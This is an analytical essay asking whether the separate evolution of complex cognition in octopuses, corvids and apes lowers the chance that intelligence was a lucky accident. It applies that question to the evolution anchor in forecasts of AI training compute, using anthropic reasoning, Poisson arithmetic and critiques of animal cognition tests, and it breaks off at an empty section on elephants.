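# Separate origins of complex cognition in cephalopods, corvids and primates as a test of whether intelligence was a lucky accident

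## How much computation did evolution use, and why might the figure mislead?

Complex cognition is flexible problem-solving across several domains, such as tool use, planning and learning from others, that simple conditioning does not easily explain. Humans and the other great apes have it, and researchers have also reported it in crows and ravens, which are corvids, and in octopuses, which are cephalopods. The lineages leading to humans and octopuses split more than half a billion years ago, when neither had much of a brain. These cases matter for forecasting artificial intelligence because some forecasts use the history of animal brains to estimate how much computation it takes to produce a mind like ours. That history comes from a single planet, and it is one where evolution did produce such a mind.

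### The evolution anchor

Developers train a modern AI system by trial and error. The system makes a guess, the training procedure scores it and adjusts the system's internal settings, and the cycle repeats, often billions of times. Each cycle takes arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine, or by analogy a brain, performs them. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains that bigger systems and harder tasks need more computation and so more money. A forecaster who knew how much computation a system with human abilities required could therefore estimate when somebody would be able to pay for it.

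Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) draws six candidate estimates, or "anchors", from biology. One is the computation a human brain performs while its owner grows up, which comes to 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years). But a child's brain starts with a design that natural selection took a very long time to find, and Cotra's evolution anchor includes that search as well. It is an estimate of the computation that all animal nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans, and it applies if engineers' methods search about as efficiently as natural selection does.

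The estimate is a product of three rough numbers:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

To estimate the time involved, Cotra reasoned that the first nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split from other complex-celled life, since virtually all animals have neurons of some form. She put the split at about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. For the number of animals, she used nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms, of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at any moment. She assumed that each worm's nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. That is little more than one operation per second for each of the roughly 7,500 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) in the laboratory nematode *C. elegans*.

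Cotra compared nematodes, on which the estimate of evolution's computation is based, with humans. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as the nematodes' 10^25. But the human population has been that large for only a very small fraction of evolutionary time, while the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed much the same. Large brains therefore contribute little when averaged over the whole period.

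All three factors are guesses, and Cotra wrote that she had not investigated them very thoroughly. An older calculation, in Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), gives some idea of how far off they could be. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one, and still cruder or finer models take less or more. They concluded that a computer would have to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to replay a billion years of evolution in one year, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Cotra's 10^41 falls towards the low end of this range, but the top of the range is 10^13 times the bottom.

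Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% in her combined forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call it a "soft upper bound" on the computation engineers should need. Cotra treated it similarly, judging it "very likely" that this much computation, or some route requiring less, would suffice with the algorithms of 2020. The argument for an upper bound is that natural selection is an inefficient way to find intelligence. Much of it acts on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer who avoided such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but said they had no good basis for choosing among these. Karnofsky calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" for a similar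 reason. Cotra nevertheless left her figure unchanged, partly because she might have undercounted elsewhere, for instance by omitting the forerunners of true neurons.

The bound is soft because it could still be too low. Cotra put the chance that the real requirement exceeds the evolution anchor at about 10%. This is separate from the 10% weight she gave the anchor itself. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, she spread 90% of the probability over all the anchors and reserved the other 10% for the possibility that they are all serious underestimates.

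### Sonar and intelligence

Calling 10^41 FLOP an upper bound relies on the inference that this much computation is enough because evolution produced human intelligence with it. In his lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Carl Shulman tests this inference on sonar, which also evolved on Earth. A naive engineer might note that sonar and human intelligence each appeared within about four billion years and conclude that neither can be extremely hard to evolve.

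Finding sonar on Earth is evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, hardly any planet would have it and we would not expect to find it on ours. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because only intelligent creatures ask how hard intelligence is to evolve. They will find that it evolved on their planet whether it evolves almost everywhere or almost nowhere.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave observers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with two imaginary universes. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce a civilisation. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces one. Every civilisation in either universe would find that intelligence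 had evolved on its own planet. The fact that humans evolved therefore does not distinguish the two, unless we accept a principle on which our existence favours the first universe because it contains far more observers like us. Some philosophers accept this principle, but it is disputed and has some strange consequences.

The estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers one run of evolution that produced intelligence. It leaves out any runs that may have failed elsewhere.

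### Hard steps and the size of the correction

Shulman and Bostrom put Earth's total habitable period at about 5.5 billion years, of which somewhat more than one billion remains. A hard step is an evolutionary change that intelligence requires and that, once its prerequisites are in place, would on average take longer to occur than the planet stays habitable. Such a change can still happen in time, but only by luck.

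The longer an evolutionary step is expected to take, the more luck it needs. If the step has the same small chance of occurring every year, and its expected wait is much longer than the planet's habitable period, the probability that it happens is roughly the habitable period divided by the expected wait. For a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, a step that takes 5.5 million billion years on average will happen on about one planet in a million. Several less improbable steps can be just as unlikely in combination. If two successive steps each have an expected wait a thousand times the habitable period, both will happen on about one planet in two million, because their probabilities multiply and the steps must occur in the right order.

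The time an evolutionary step took is a poor guide to how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom explain why with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Imagine people who must each pick five locks by trial and error within an hour, where some locks take seconds on average and others take ten or a hundred hours. You hear only about those who opened all five. Among them, the hard locks all took similar times to open, because anyone who spent longer on one ran out of time and dropped out of the sample. Even a lock with an average picking time of a million years would seem to have taken something like a quarter of an hour. So a step that took a few hundred million years on Earth may have been moderately hard or nearly impossible.

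If one Earth-like planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, rerunning evolution until it succeeded would take a million planets on average, and the computation required could rise from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. The upward correction is the factor by which one must multiply the evolution anchor if Earth was luckier than average. Shulman and Bostrom warned that it could amount to "many, many orders of magnitude". Ahuja and Schmidt list a selection-effect correction of up to six orders of magnitude, the same as in this example.

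The correction in the example could be at most a million, and it could be much less, depending on which step was lucky. Suppose the rare event was the origin of life or of multicellular bodies. Then the failed planets never had animals with neurons, so they performed none of the computation that the anchor counts. Engineers wouldn't have to repeat the step either. As Shulman remarks, people building AI don't need to design multicellularity because they "already have computers". The anchor could therefore stay at 10^41 even if Earth was extremely lucky.

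If the rare event was instead the change from simple nerve nets to large, flexible brains, the typical failed planet would have had worms and perhaps fish, or their equivalents, for hundreds of millions of years without getting any further. A faithful rerun would have to simulate all of those animals, though an engineer could save some computation by storing the state of the simulation just before the difficult change and retrying from there. A forecaster who wants to correct the anchor therefore needs to estimate how much of Earth's luck, if any, came after the first nervous systems.

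### Where convergence comes in

Neither the fossil dates nor the human lineage can settle whether intelligence was a lucky accident. Every step needed to produce us must have happened once among our ancestors, however unlikely it was, or we would not exist. But our existence did not require any other animal to become intelligent. Octopus intelligence, like sonar in bats and dolphins, is therefore not guaranteed by this selection effect. If large, flexible brains were extremely unlikely to evolve, we would not expect to find them in a lineage that played no part in producing us.

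The last common ancestor of two lineages is the most recent species from which both descend. For humans and octopuses, according to Shulman and Bostrom, it was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Convergence is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Flight in birds, bats and insects is an example, because their common ancestor could not fly. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. For example, the eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies all detect light with proteins called opsins, which the three inherited from their common ancestor.

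That last example also shows why the two are hard to separate. These eyes evolved convergently and have very different anatomy, yet in every lineage they use inherited opsins and develop under the control of some of the same inherited genes. The number of separate origins therefore shows that eyes evolve easily once opsins exist, but opsins themselves may have been hard to evolve. Brains raise the same problem, since octopuses, crows and apes all inherited neurons from their shared ancestors.

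Shulman and Bostrom therefore limit their conclusion to the evolution from primitive nervous systems to the fairly complex brains of animals such as corvids, elephants and dolphins. Their argument, which depends on the animal evidence, is that complex cognition arose several times once nervous systems existed, so the later stages of brain evolution were probably not hard steps.

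## Why does a second intelligent lineage tell us something that our own does not?

One argument holds that because evolution produced human intelligence, producing it is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process. If so, it should not be extremely hard for engineers either, and they will probably manage it before long. The observation selection effect undermines the first step, and Shulman and Bostrom try to defend that step with evidence of intelligence in animal lineages other than our own.

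### The argument step by step

1. Intelligent observers always find that every step necessary for their own evolution happened at least once among their ancestors, however unlikely the step was.
2. Being an observer does not require that any of these steps happened a second time, or in a lineage outside the observers' ancestry.
3. If a step was extremely unlikely, nearly all observers will therefore find that it happened on their planet only once, in their own line.
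4. On Earth, complex learning, memory and tool use evolved in several lineages outside ours, from common ancestors that lacked them.
5. So it was not extremely unlikely that these abilities would evolve from those ancestors on a planet like Earth.
6. Our credence (degree of belief) that intelligence was hard to evolve is the sum of our credences in all the particular ways it could have been hard. Ruling out one of them lowers the total.

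The claim about Earth's animals depends on how long ago their lineages split from ours. The octopus lineage split from ours at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom put the split with corvids at about 300 million years ago and with elephants at about 100 million.

The conclusion about how easily these abilities evolve is conditional on the ancestors that all these animals share, including any luck that went into producing those ancestors, and it covers only the abilities that the other animals reached. It also depends on a crow or an octopus having taken roughly the same step as our ancestors did, rather than reaching similar behaviour by a quite different route. Shulman and Bostrom therefore say that convergence can refute the claim that a particular innovation is exceedingly difficult, "given certain assumptions about their underlying mechanisms".

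### Ten rooms or a thousand

Whether our own existence is evidence about evolution depends on which rule of probability we use, and the choice is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the rooms. You then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

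Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which is some group you belong to, such as "humans" or "intelligent beings". Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everybody finds themselves in a room whichever way the coin lands. You were certain to get a low number if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000 chance if it landed tails. Seeing a low number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101.

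The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so under SIA tails is 100 times as likely as heads before you see your number. Seeing a low number then favours heads by a factor of 100, which cancels the first factor and leaves you at even odds.

For evolution, finding yourself in a room corresponds to finding that intelligence evolved on your planet. The room number corresponds to a fact about the planet that could have been otherwise, such as whether it has crows. Under SSA, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, but the existence of crows might be. Shulman and Bostrom give a numerical example using echolocation. Suppose we think it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with observers have echolocating animals.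 Once we find echolocation on Earth, the second hypothesis becomes 100 times as likely as the first, so its probability rises from 50% to about 99%.

An SSA user still has to choose a reference class, and the choice can change the answer. If that class includes only people who have already seen a low room number, SSA gives even odds. Shulman makes the choice explicit by sampling planets instead of people, treating Earth as a random draw from all planets that have civilisations.

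The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like us they predict, so for anyone who accepts it, the animal record hardly matters. A universe where most planets with life produce a civilisation has about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as one where only one planet in 10^1000 does. Someone who accepts SIA and began undecided should therefore think easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. Even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable, she should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. Shulman describes this as almost an a priori argument, which holds "almost regardless of data". He and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives any positive probability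 to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are.

SIA is less decisive about moderate difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that advanced civilisations run vast numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. A few civilisations could then use up most of the computing resources, and once they had, easier evolution would add hardly any observers. They conclude that SIA still allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Luck by a factor of a million might fall within that range, so the animal record could still be of some use to someone who accepts SIA. Under SSA, the animal record is one of the few kinds of evidence available.

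Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that observers need no special rules, because the same structure of inference applies to any set of things when we are uncertain how the sample was selected. The case for learning from other lineages does not seem to depend on anything special about observers either. Suppose a journalist telephones only lottery winners. A winner who takes the call cannot work out the odds from her own ticket, since the journalist would not have called a loser. But if three of her neighbours also bought tickets and won, she has good reason to think the odds were favourable.

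### What three separate origins would show

Suppose that, on planets with civilisations, complex cognition also evolves a certain number of times on average outside the line that leads to the civilisation. If these separate origins happen independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events. With an average of *m*, the probability of exactly *k* origins is

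P(*k*) = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

Octopuses, corvids and elephants give *k* = 3. If the average is 3, the probability is 27 × 0.0498 / 6, or 0.22. If the average is one in a million, it is about 10^−18 / 6, or roughly 2 in 10^19. Three separate origins are therefore about 10^18 times as probable if complex cognition evolves readily as if it almost never does.

It makes a large difference how many of the origins really were separate:

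| Average number of separate origins per planet | Probability of exactly one | Probability of exactly three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00015 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.7 × 10^−7 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1.7 × 10^−19 |

One separate origin is enough to count heavily against extreme luck. If octopuses were the only case, the evidence would still favour an average of 3 such origins per planet over an average of one in a million by a factor of about 150,000. But a single case hardly distinguishes an average of 3 from an average of 0.1, at which about nine planets in ten would have no second intelligent lineage. Telling those apart takes several cases, and three origins favour the average of 3 by a factor of about 1,500. These figures assume that the origins are independent. If something about Earth favoured all three lineages at once, they would be weaker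 evidence than three independent cases.

### From 50% to 40%

The factor of 10^18 is large enough to settle whether the evolution from the common ancestors to crow-level minds was extremely unlikely, but intelligence could still have been hard to evolve for other reasons.

Imagine that you start with 50% credence that human intelligence was hard to evolve, and that you have no idea where the difficulty lay. You spread the 50% equally over luck before the common ancestors, luck between those ancestors and crow-level minds, and luck after crow-level minds. If the luck came early, then any planet with observers already has the fortunate ancestors, and other lineages can develop complex cognition from there quite easily. If it came late, crow-level minds are common and human-level minds are rare. Either way, three separate origins are as probable as they would be if the whole process were easy.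 The three origins therefore count against only one of the possibilities:

| Where the luck came | Credence before | Probability of three origins | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (intelligence is easy to evolve) | 50% | 0.22 | 60% |
| Before the common ancestors | 16.7% | 0.22 | 20% |
| Between the common ancestors and crow-level minds | 16.7% | 1.7 × 10^−19 | practically 0% |
| After crow-level minds | 16.7% | 0.22 | 20% |

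Ruling out the middle possibility leaves 83.3% of the probability, which is then scaled up to 100%. Credence that intelligence was hard to evolve falls from 50% to 40%. A hundred separate origins would also leave it at 40%, because the middle possibility is already ruled out.

The result depends on the starting credence and how it is split between stages. Someone who began at 90%, with the same equal split, would fall to about 86%. Someone who began at 50% but put four fifths of that on the middle stretch would fall to about 17%. Shulman and Bostrom give one reason for putting more weight on later stages: if the innovations that matter for designing AI mostly came after the first nervous systems, then the stretch covered by convergence is a large part of what engineers need to worry about. Shulman says in his slides that under SSA the data change our credences, but not by extreme amounts,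 and that the answer depends on the credences we began with.

This arithmetic also applies to a bolder argument based on the same animals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the basis for calling human intelligence a hard step is uncertain, partly because the octopus, a mollusc, uses tools even though its common ancestor with mammals was presumably a small, unintelligent marine worm. The octopus is good evidence that reaching octopus-level intelligence was not a hard step. It is much weaker evidence for the claim about human intelligence, since a planet could have many lineages like octopuses and still very rarely produce anything like us.

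### Lineages that stayed simple

The worry about the evolution anchor is that intelligence might fail to evolve on most planets. Most animal lineages on Earth never developed anything like a crow's intelligence, even though some, such as jellyfish and nematodes, have had as long as we have. But a planet needs only one lineage to succeed, so the failure of most lineages doesn't show that most planets would fail.

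Suppose a planet has 10,000 lineages descended from simple wormlike ancestors, and each has a 3 in 10,000 chance of evolving complex cognition. A biologist who followed any one of them would almost certainly not see it evolve. But on average three lineages would evolve it, and the chance that at least one does is 95%, so complex cognition would appear on nearly all such planets despite being very rare among lineages. The lineages that never evolved it would not add anything to the anchor, because Cotra's estimate already counts the nervous systems of all animals, including those that stayed simple.

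Powell and Mariscal (2015) make the same point about eyes in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*. Of the roughly 70 lineages with eyespots, the vast majority never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. Powell and Mariscal argue that this does not count against the claim that eyes would evolve again if life's history were repeated, because an outcome with a small chance of occurring each time can still become likely if a single history of life offers enough opportunities. A few genuine repeats among many failures can therefore be powerful evidence that an outcome is likely to recur.

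Some lineages may also have stayed simple because intelligence would not have been a net benefit. Better brains use more energy and often take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. The philosopher Rachell Powell, who wrote the 2015 paper with Carlos Mariscal, told the physicist Sean Carroll on his Mindscape podcast that there is no evidence that any trait is always fitter than the alternatives. She said intelligence sometimes helps, but sometimes an animal does better by being stupid and grazing on an easy food source. A long record of simple animals therefore doesn't show that complex brains repeatedly failed to evolve where they would have been useful.

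The number of lineages still matters. If the planet in the example had 100 lineages instead of 10,000, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 3%. If the success rate per lineage is low, a planet needs a large and varied animal kingdom for a success to be likely, and Earth has had one.

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued against the idea of alien civilisations, which Mayr and Sagan (1996) debated in print. According to a summary on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, he accepted that life might be common but pointed out that only one of some 50 billion species that have existed on Earth produced a civilisation. This ratio is weak evidence in either direction, because the one success is our own and we were bound to find it. If each of 50 billion species had a 1 in 50 billion chance, about 63% of planets like Earth would produce at least one civilisation, but the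 true chance per species could be a billion times smaller. Crows and octopuses are better evidence about how likely their own abilities were to evolve, because we could have existed without them having those abilities.

### Would evolution repeat itself?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a version of this argument in *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding "the tape of life" to the Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago, and letting it play again. The Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in the Canadian Rockies, preserves many strange animals from that period, and Gould thought no biologist could have predicted from them which groups would survive. He concluded that survival had been largely haphazard and that a replay would lead to a radically different set of animals. He thought the human mind would probably not appear again in a thousand replays.

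Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on the Burgess Shale Gould had celebrated in that book, came to the opposite conclusion. In a lecture summary published by the University of Edinburgh, he rejects the idea that human intelligence was a glorious accident. He argues that evolution shows "an eerie predictability" because the same biological solutions keep evolving from independent starting points.

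Powell and Mariscal think Gould's critics have often misjudged the evidence from convergence, partly because they misread his thesis. Gould expected evolution to repeat itself among animals that had inherited the same way of building a body. *Anolis* lizards, for example, evolved similar forms on separate Caribbean islands from very similar ancestors. Sticklebacks in isolated glacial lakes lost much of their pelvic armour through changes to the same inherited gene. We can learn from such cases how sticklebacks or *Anolis* lizards tend to evolve, but little about what would have happened if the first animals had been different.

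A trait that has evolved many times may be weaker evidence against luck than one that has evolved only a few times. Flowers adapted to hummingbirds have evolved nearly 20 times, but all within a narrow group of plants and only where there were hummingbirds to pollinate them. Powell and Mariscal give more weight to cases where the lineages used different developmental machinery, the trait is specific enough to be interesting, and the conditions for it are likely to be widespread. They suggest using the distance between two lineages on the evolutionary tree as a rough guide to independence, but warn that distant relatives can still share old developmental genes. By that guide, octopuses are better evidence than elephants, which are better evidence than a second species of ape.

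*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) notes that estimates of how much computation evolution performed do not address how contingent human-like intelligence was. It contrasts two earlier transitions. Single cells have organised themselves into larger groups many times, so that change looks highly repeatable, whereas the biochemist Nick Lane regards the merger of simpler cells that gave rise to complex cells as extremely contingent. Here too, the evidence comes from repeated origins, because a transition that happened once, in our own ancestry, could have been easy or nearly impossible.

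Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton point out in *Convergent minds* that Gould's thesis concerned the particular body plans of animals, which leaves open whether minds are equally accidental. In *Contingency and Convergence*, Powell (2020) defends part of Gould's case about bodies but argues that cognition evolves convergently. Powell thinks, however, that the abilities behind cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the knowledge of the last, were contingent and probably very rare.

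The 2015 paper with Mariscal treats the camera-type eyes of vertebrates and molluscs as repeats of one another, without discussing observer selection. This is a gap because we are vertebrates, and if intelligence requires good eyes, observers will always find good eyes in their own lineage. Only the eyes outside our ancestry can therefore help us judge how lucky Earth was.

Powell's later work does address the observer selection effect. *Contingency and Convergence* covers it when discussing life elsewhere in the universe. In the interview with Carroll, Powell also said that our existence shows that intelligence is consistent with the laws of physics, but not how common it is.

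A case of convergence has to avoid two separate problems, observer selection and shared inheritance. *Anolis* lizards lie outside our ancestry, so observer selection did not guarantee that we would find them, but they share too much inheritance to count as independent trials. Octopus intelligence also evolved outside our ancestry, and octopuses and humans have been evolving separately for more than half a billion years.

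## What counts as complex cognition, and what do apes, elephants and dolphins show?

An elephant or an octopus is a useful second trial only if it evolved a trait that our ancestors also had to evolve. Researchers must be able to define that trait without mentioning humans, since otherwise "intelligent" would just mean "like us". They must also be able to test for it in animals with trunks, flippers or suckers. Finally, the trait must be a plausible stage on the way to human intelligence. Homing pigeons navigate very well and bees have a complex system of communication, but a lineage could perfect either skill without getting better at solving problems in general.

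These requirements conflict. The criterion "learns from experience" can apply to any kind of body, but almost all animals meet it. Using grammar is certainly a stage on the way to human intelligence, but probably only humans do it.

### Four abilities and their tests

A common compromise comes from *The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004), which compared corvids with apes. Emery and Clayton argued that complex cognition without language consists of four abilities: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection. They credited an animal with understanding only if its reasoning goes beyond simple conditioning, which is repeating whatever has brought a reward before.

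Causal reasoning is understanding why an action works. Researchers look for it in how animals make and choose tools, and in social life, where the causes are other animals' desires and beliefs. An animal that represents those causes can predict what a rival will do.

Flexibility is the ability to apply old learning to a new case. In one standard test, an animal learns which of two objects hides food, then gets a new pair of objects, then another. Monkeys, apes and several corvids work out a rule that fits every pair: choose the same object again if it hid food, and switch if it did not. Pigeons learned each pair from scratch. In another test, researchers reward an animal for choosing A over B, B over C and C over D, then offer it B and D, which it has never seen together.

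Imagination means representing things that are not in view. The classic evidence comes from the early twentieth century, when Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of chimpanzees' reach and they apparently worked out, without training, that they could use sticks and boxes to get it. Sceptics have attributed this to trial and error. In a later experiment on cooperation, chimpanzees, unlike rhesus monkeys, could swap roles with their partner, but they failed on the first attempt after the swap.

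Prospection is acting for a future need. It is hard to test because an animal that stores food may do so only because it is hungry now. A good experiment has to separate what the animal wants now from what it will want later.

None of the four abilities is defined in terms of hands or speech, so in principle they can be tested in any animal. But Emery and Clayton arrived at them by asking what corvids and apes have in common, so the list may miss abilities that matter more in the sea or to an animal that lives alone.

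### Four objections

The most common objection is that simple learning explains the results. Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of Comprehension of Cause-Effect Relations in Tool-Using Capuchin Monkeys*, gave four capuchins a transparent tube with food inside and a hole in the floor that acted as a trap. A monkey that pushed the food with a stick from the wrong end lost it down the hole. One of the four learned to push from the correct end. When the experimenters turned the tube over so that the trap was on top and harmless, she still avoided it. She had probably learned a rule about where to put the stick without understanding what the hole did.

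Researchers usually answer this objection by changing the task, as in turning the trap over, so that a learned rule and real understanding lead to different behaviour. They can also count only an animal's first attempt, before any reward could teach it. Emery and Clayton concede that the role of conditioning in wild tool use is unclear, because nobody has followed in enough detail how the animals acquire the behaviour. They therefore give more weight to new solutions in the laboratory.

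Whether the learning is "simple" may not matter much for judging how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If elephants and apes both solve unfamiliar problems through unusually powerful associative learning, then that kind of learning evolved twice, and it could well be a stage on the way to our own minds. The objection that the learning is simple is serious when an animal has learned only one narrow trick, as the capuchin with the tube probably had.

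A second complaint is that samples are small, with several of the best-known results coming from one or two animals. One animal is enough to show that its species can do something, provided the experimenters have ruled out chance and unintended cues from people, but it is not enough to rank species against each other. Primatologists have responded by pooling laboratories. For *The Evolution of Primate Short-Term Memory* (2022), the ManyPrimates collaboration tested 421 primates from 41 species. No comparable project exists for elephants or dolphins, which are expensive to keep and rare in captivity.

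Many tasks were also designed with primates in mind. Deaner et al. (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, point out that most primates depend heavily on sight and are good with their hands, so one procedure should suit most of them. It may not suit other animals. Several experimenters asked elephants to reach for food with a stick and found them surprisingly bad at it. But an elephant gripping a stick closes the tip of its trunk, which it also needs to smell and feel for the food. Researchers can redesign the task for each body, but then they lose the common scale that made the comparison possible.

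Finally, journals are more likely to publish studies in which animals succeed than studies in which they fail. Failures are hard to interpret, since the animal may have been bored or afraid. This bias is more worrying for the argument than small samples are, because it affects every lineage at once. Suppose the evidence for each of three lineages has a one in three chance of being an illusion. If the errors were independent, all three would be illusions only about 4% of the time. A shared bias toward publishing successes would make that outcome more likely.

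In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) tried to avoid the problems of laboratory tests by counting reports of natural behaviour. They searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for cases of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food), and took reports of tactical deception from an existing collection. They corrected each species' score for the number of papers on it, because scientists write far more about chimpanzees than about most lemurs.

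The five measures were correlated across 62 primate species, and a single factor accounted for more than 65% of the variation in them. Species that scored high on this factor also tended to have larger brains and to do better in laboratory learning tests. Correcting for research effort cannot remove every bias, because primatologists who expect cleverness from an ape may be quicker to call its behaviour deception or innovation. Still, it is somewhat reassuring that the five measures and the laboratory tests roughly agree about which primates are clever, since the two methods are very different.

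### Apes as the yardstick

The most thorough comparison of humans with other apes used the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave it to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children that young because schooling and writing had not yet influenced them. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, grouped into six scales.

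| Scale | Example of a task | Who did best |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Follow a reward as its hiding place moves | Children and chimpanzees |
| Quantities | Pick the larger of two amounts | No difference |
| Causality | Choose a tool that will work | Children and chimpanzees |
| Social learning | Copy a demonstrated solution | Children |
| Communication | Use a person's cue to find a reward | Children |
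| Theory of mind | Work out what someone was trying to do | Children |

On the three scales covering the physical world, children and chimpanzees were both right on about 68% of trials overall, and orangutans on about 59%. On the three social scales, children were right on about 74% and the apes on 33% to 36%. The percentages mean little on their own, because guessing would score a third or a half on some tasks and zero on others, so the important result is the contrast between the physical and social scales. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that human children have special skills for learning from other people, rather than simply being cleverer all round.

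De Waal and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the conditions were unequal. The children dealt with an adult of their own species and had a parent in the room, while the apes had to read the intentions of a different species. This criticism is fair for the social scales but matters less for the physical ones, where the chimpanzees kept up with the children and beat them at some tasks, such as adding quantities and using a stick.

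The battery also separates monkeys from apes less sharply than one might expect. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of the apes. Either these monkeys are closer to apes than is usually thought, or the tasks are too coarse to detect the difference. Matching the apes on this battery therefore doesn't clearly set another species apart from macaques, which nearly match them too.

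MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested a wider range of animals in *The Evolution of Self-Control*, 567 from 36 species, mostly mammals, but used only two tasks. In one, an animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching round to the open end. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and an animal made an error if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the wall. In the other, called A-not-B, the animal found food several times in one place, watched the experimenter move it, and then had to search in the new place. Species with the largest absolute brain size did best. The size of a species' social groups was a poor predictor of performance.

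Critics have questioned what the tasks measure. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the data set but argues that the result offers no insight into how self-control evolved. Holding back a movement is a much simpler skill than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* places the two at opposite ends of the scale of mental effort. Another difficulty, indicated by the title of *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, is that a small songbird can do very well on the cylinder task. After parrots did badly on it, *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* examined whether the result reflected the birds' ability or a problem with the task.

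Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed these data along with several other sets. Five tasks that another team had presented as tests of inhibition fell into two groups, which suggests that they do not measure a single ability. A-not-B was grouped with the willingness to wait for a better reward. Dunbar and Shultz also compared the animals' results with random choice, which MacLean and colleagues had not done, and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on A-not-B. They link this to a region at the very front of the brain that other mammals lack.

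If this is right, at least one part of complex cognition arose only in the primate line among the animals tested. I would not put much weight on this, since the data included few birds, and corvids and parrots do wait for larger rewards in other experiments. But it is a reason not to treat good performance on a simple task as a sign that an animal shares the abilities that led to ours.

### Why apes do not count as a separate trial

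The human and chimpanzee lineages split only 6 to 7 million years ago. Anything both inherited from their common ancestor evolved in our own ancestry, where the selection effect applies. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* explains why young children and chimpanzees do equally well on the battery's physical tasks by proposing that both still have roughly the skills of the ancestor they shared some 6 million years ago.

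The same goes for gorillas and orangutans, which branched off somewhat earlier. Even if every living ape could plan and make tools, we could not infer from that whether these abilities were likely to evolve. Chimpanzees may have evolved some abilities after the split, but these are hard to distinguish from inherited ones.

Apes are the best living evidence of what our ancestors could do several million years ago, so their abilities mark a stage that the human line passed through. An animal from a distant lineage that performs like a chimpanzee has plausibly reached a similar stage independently.

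### Elephants

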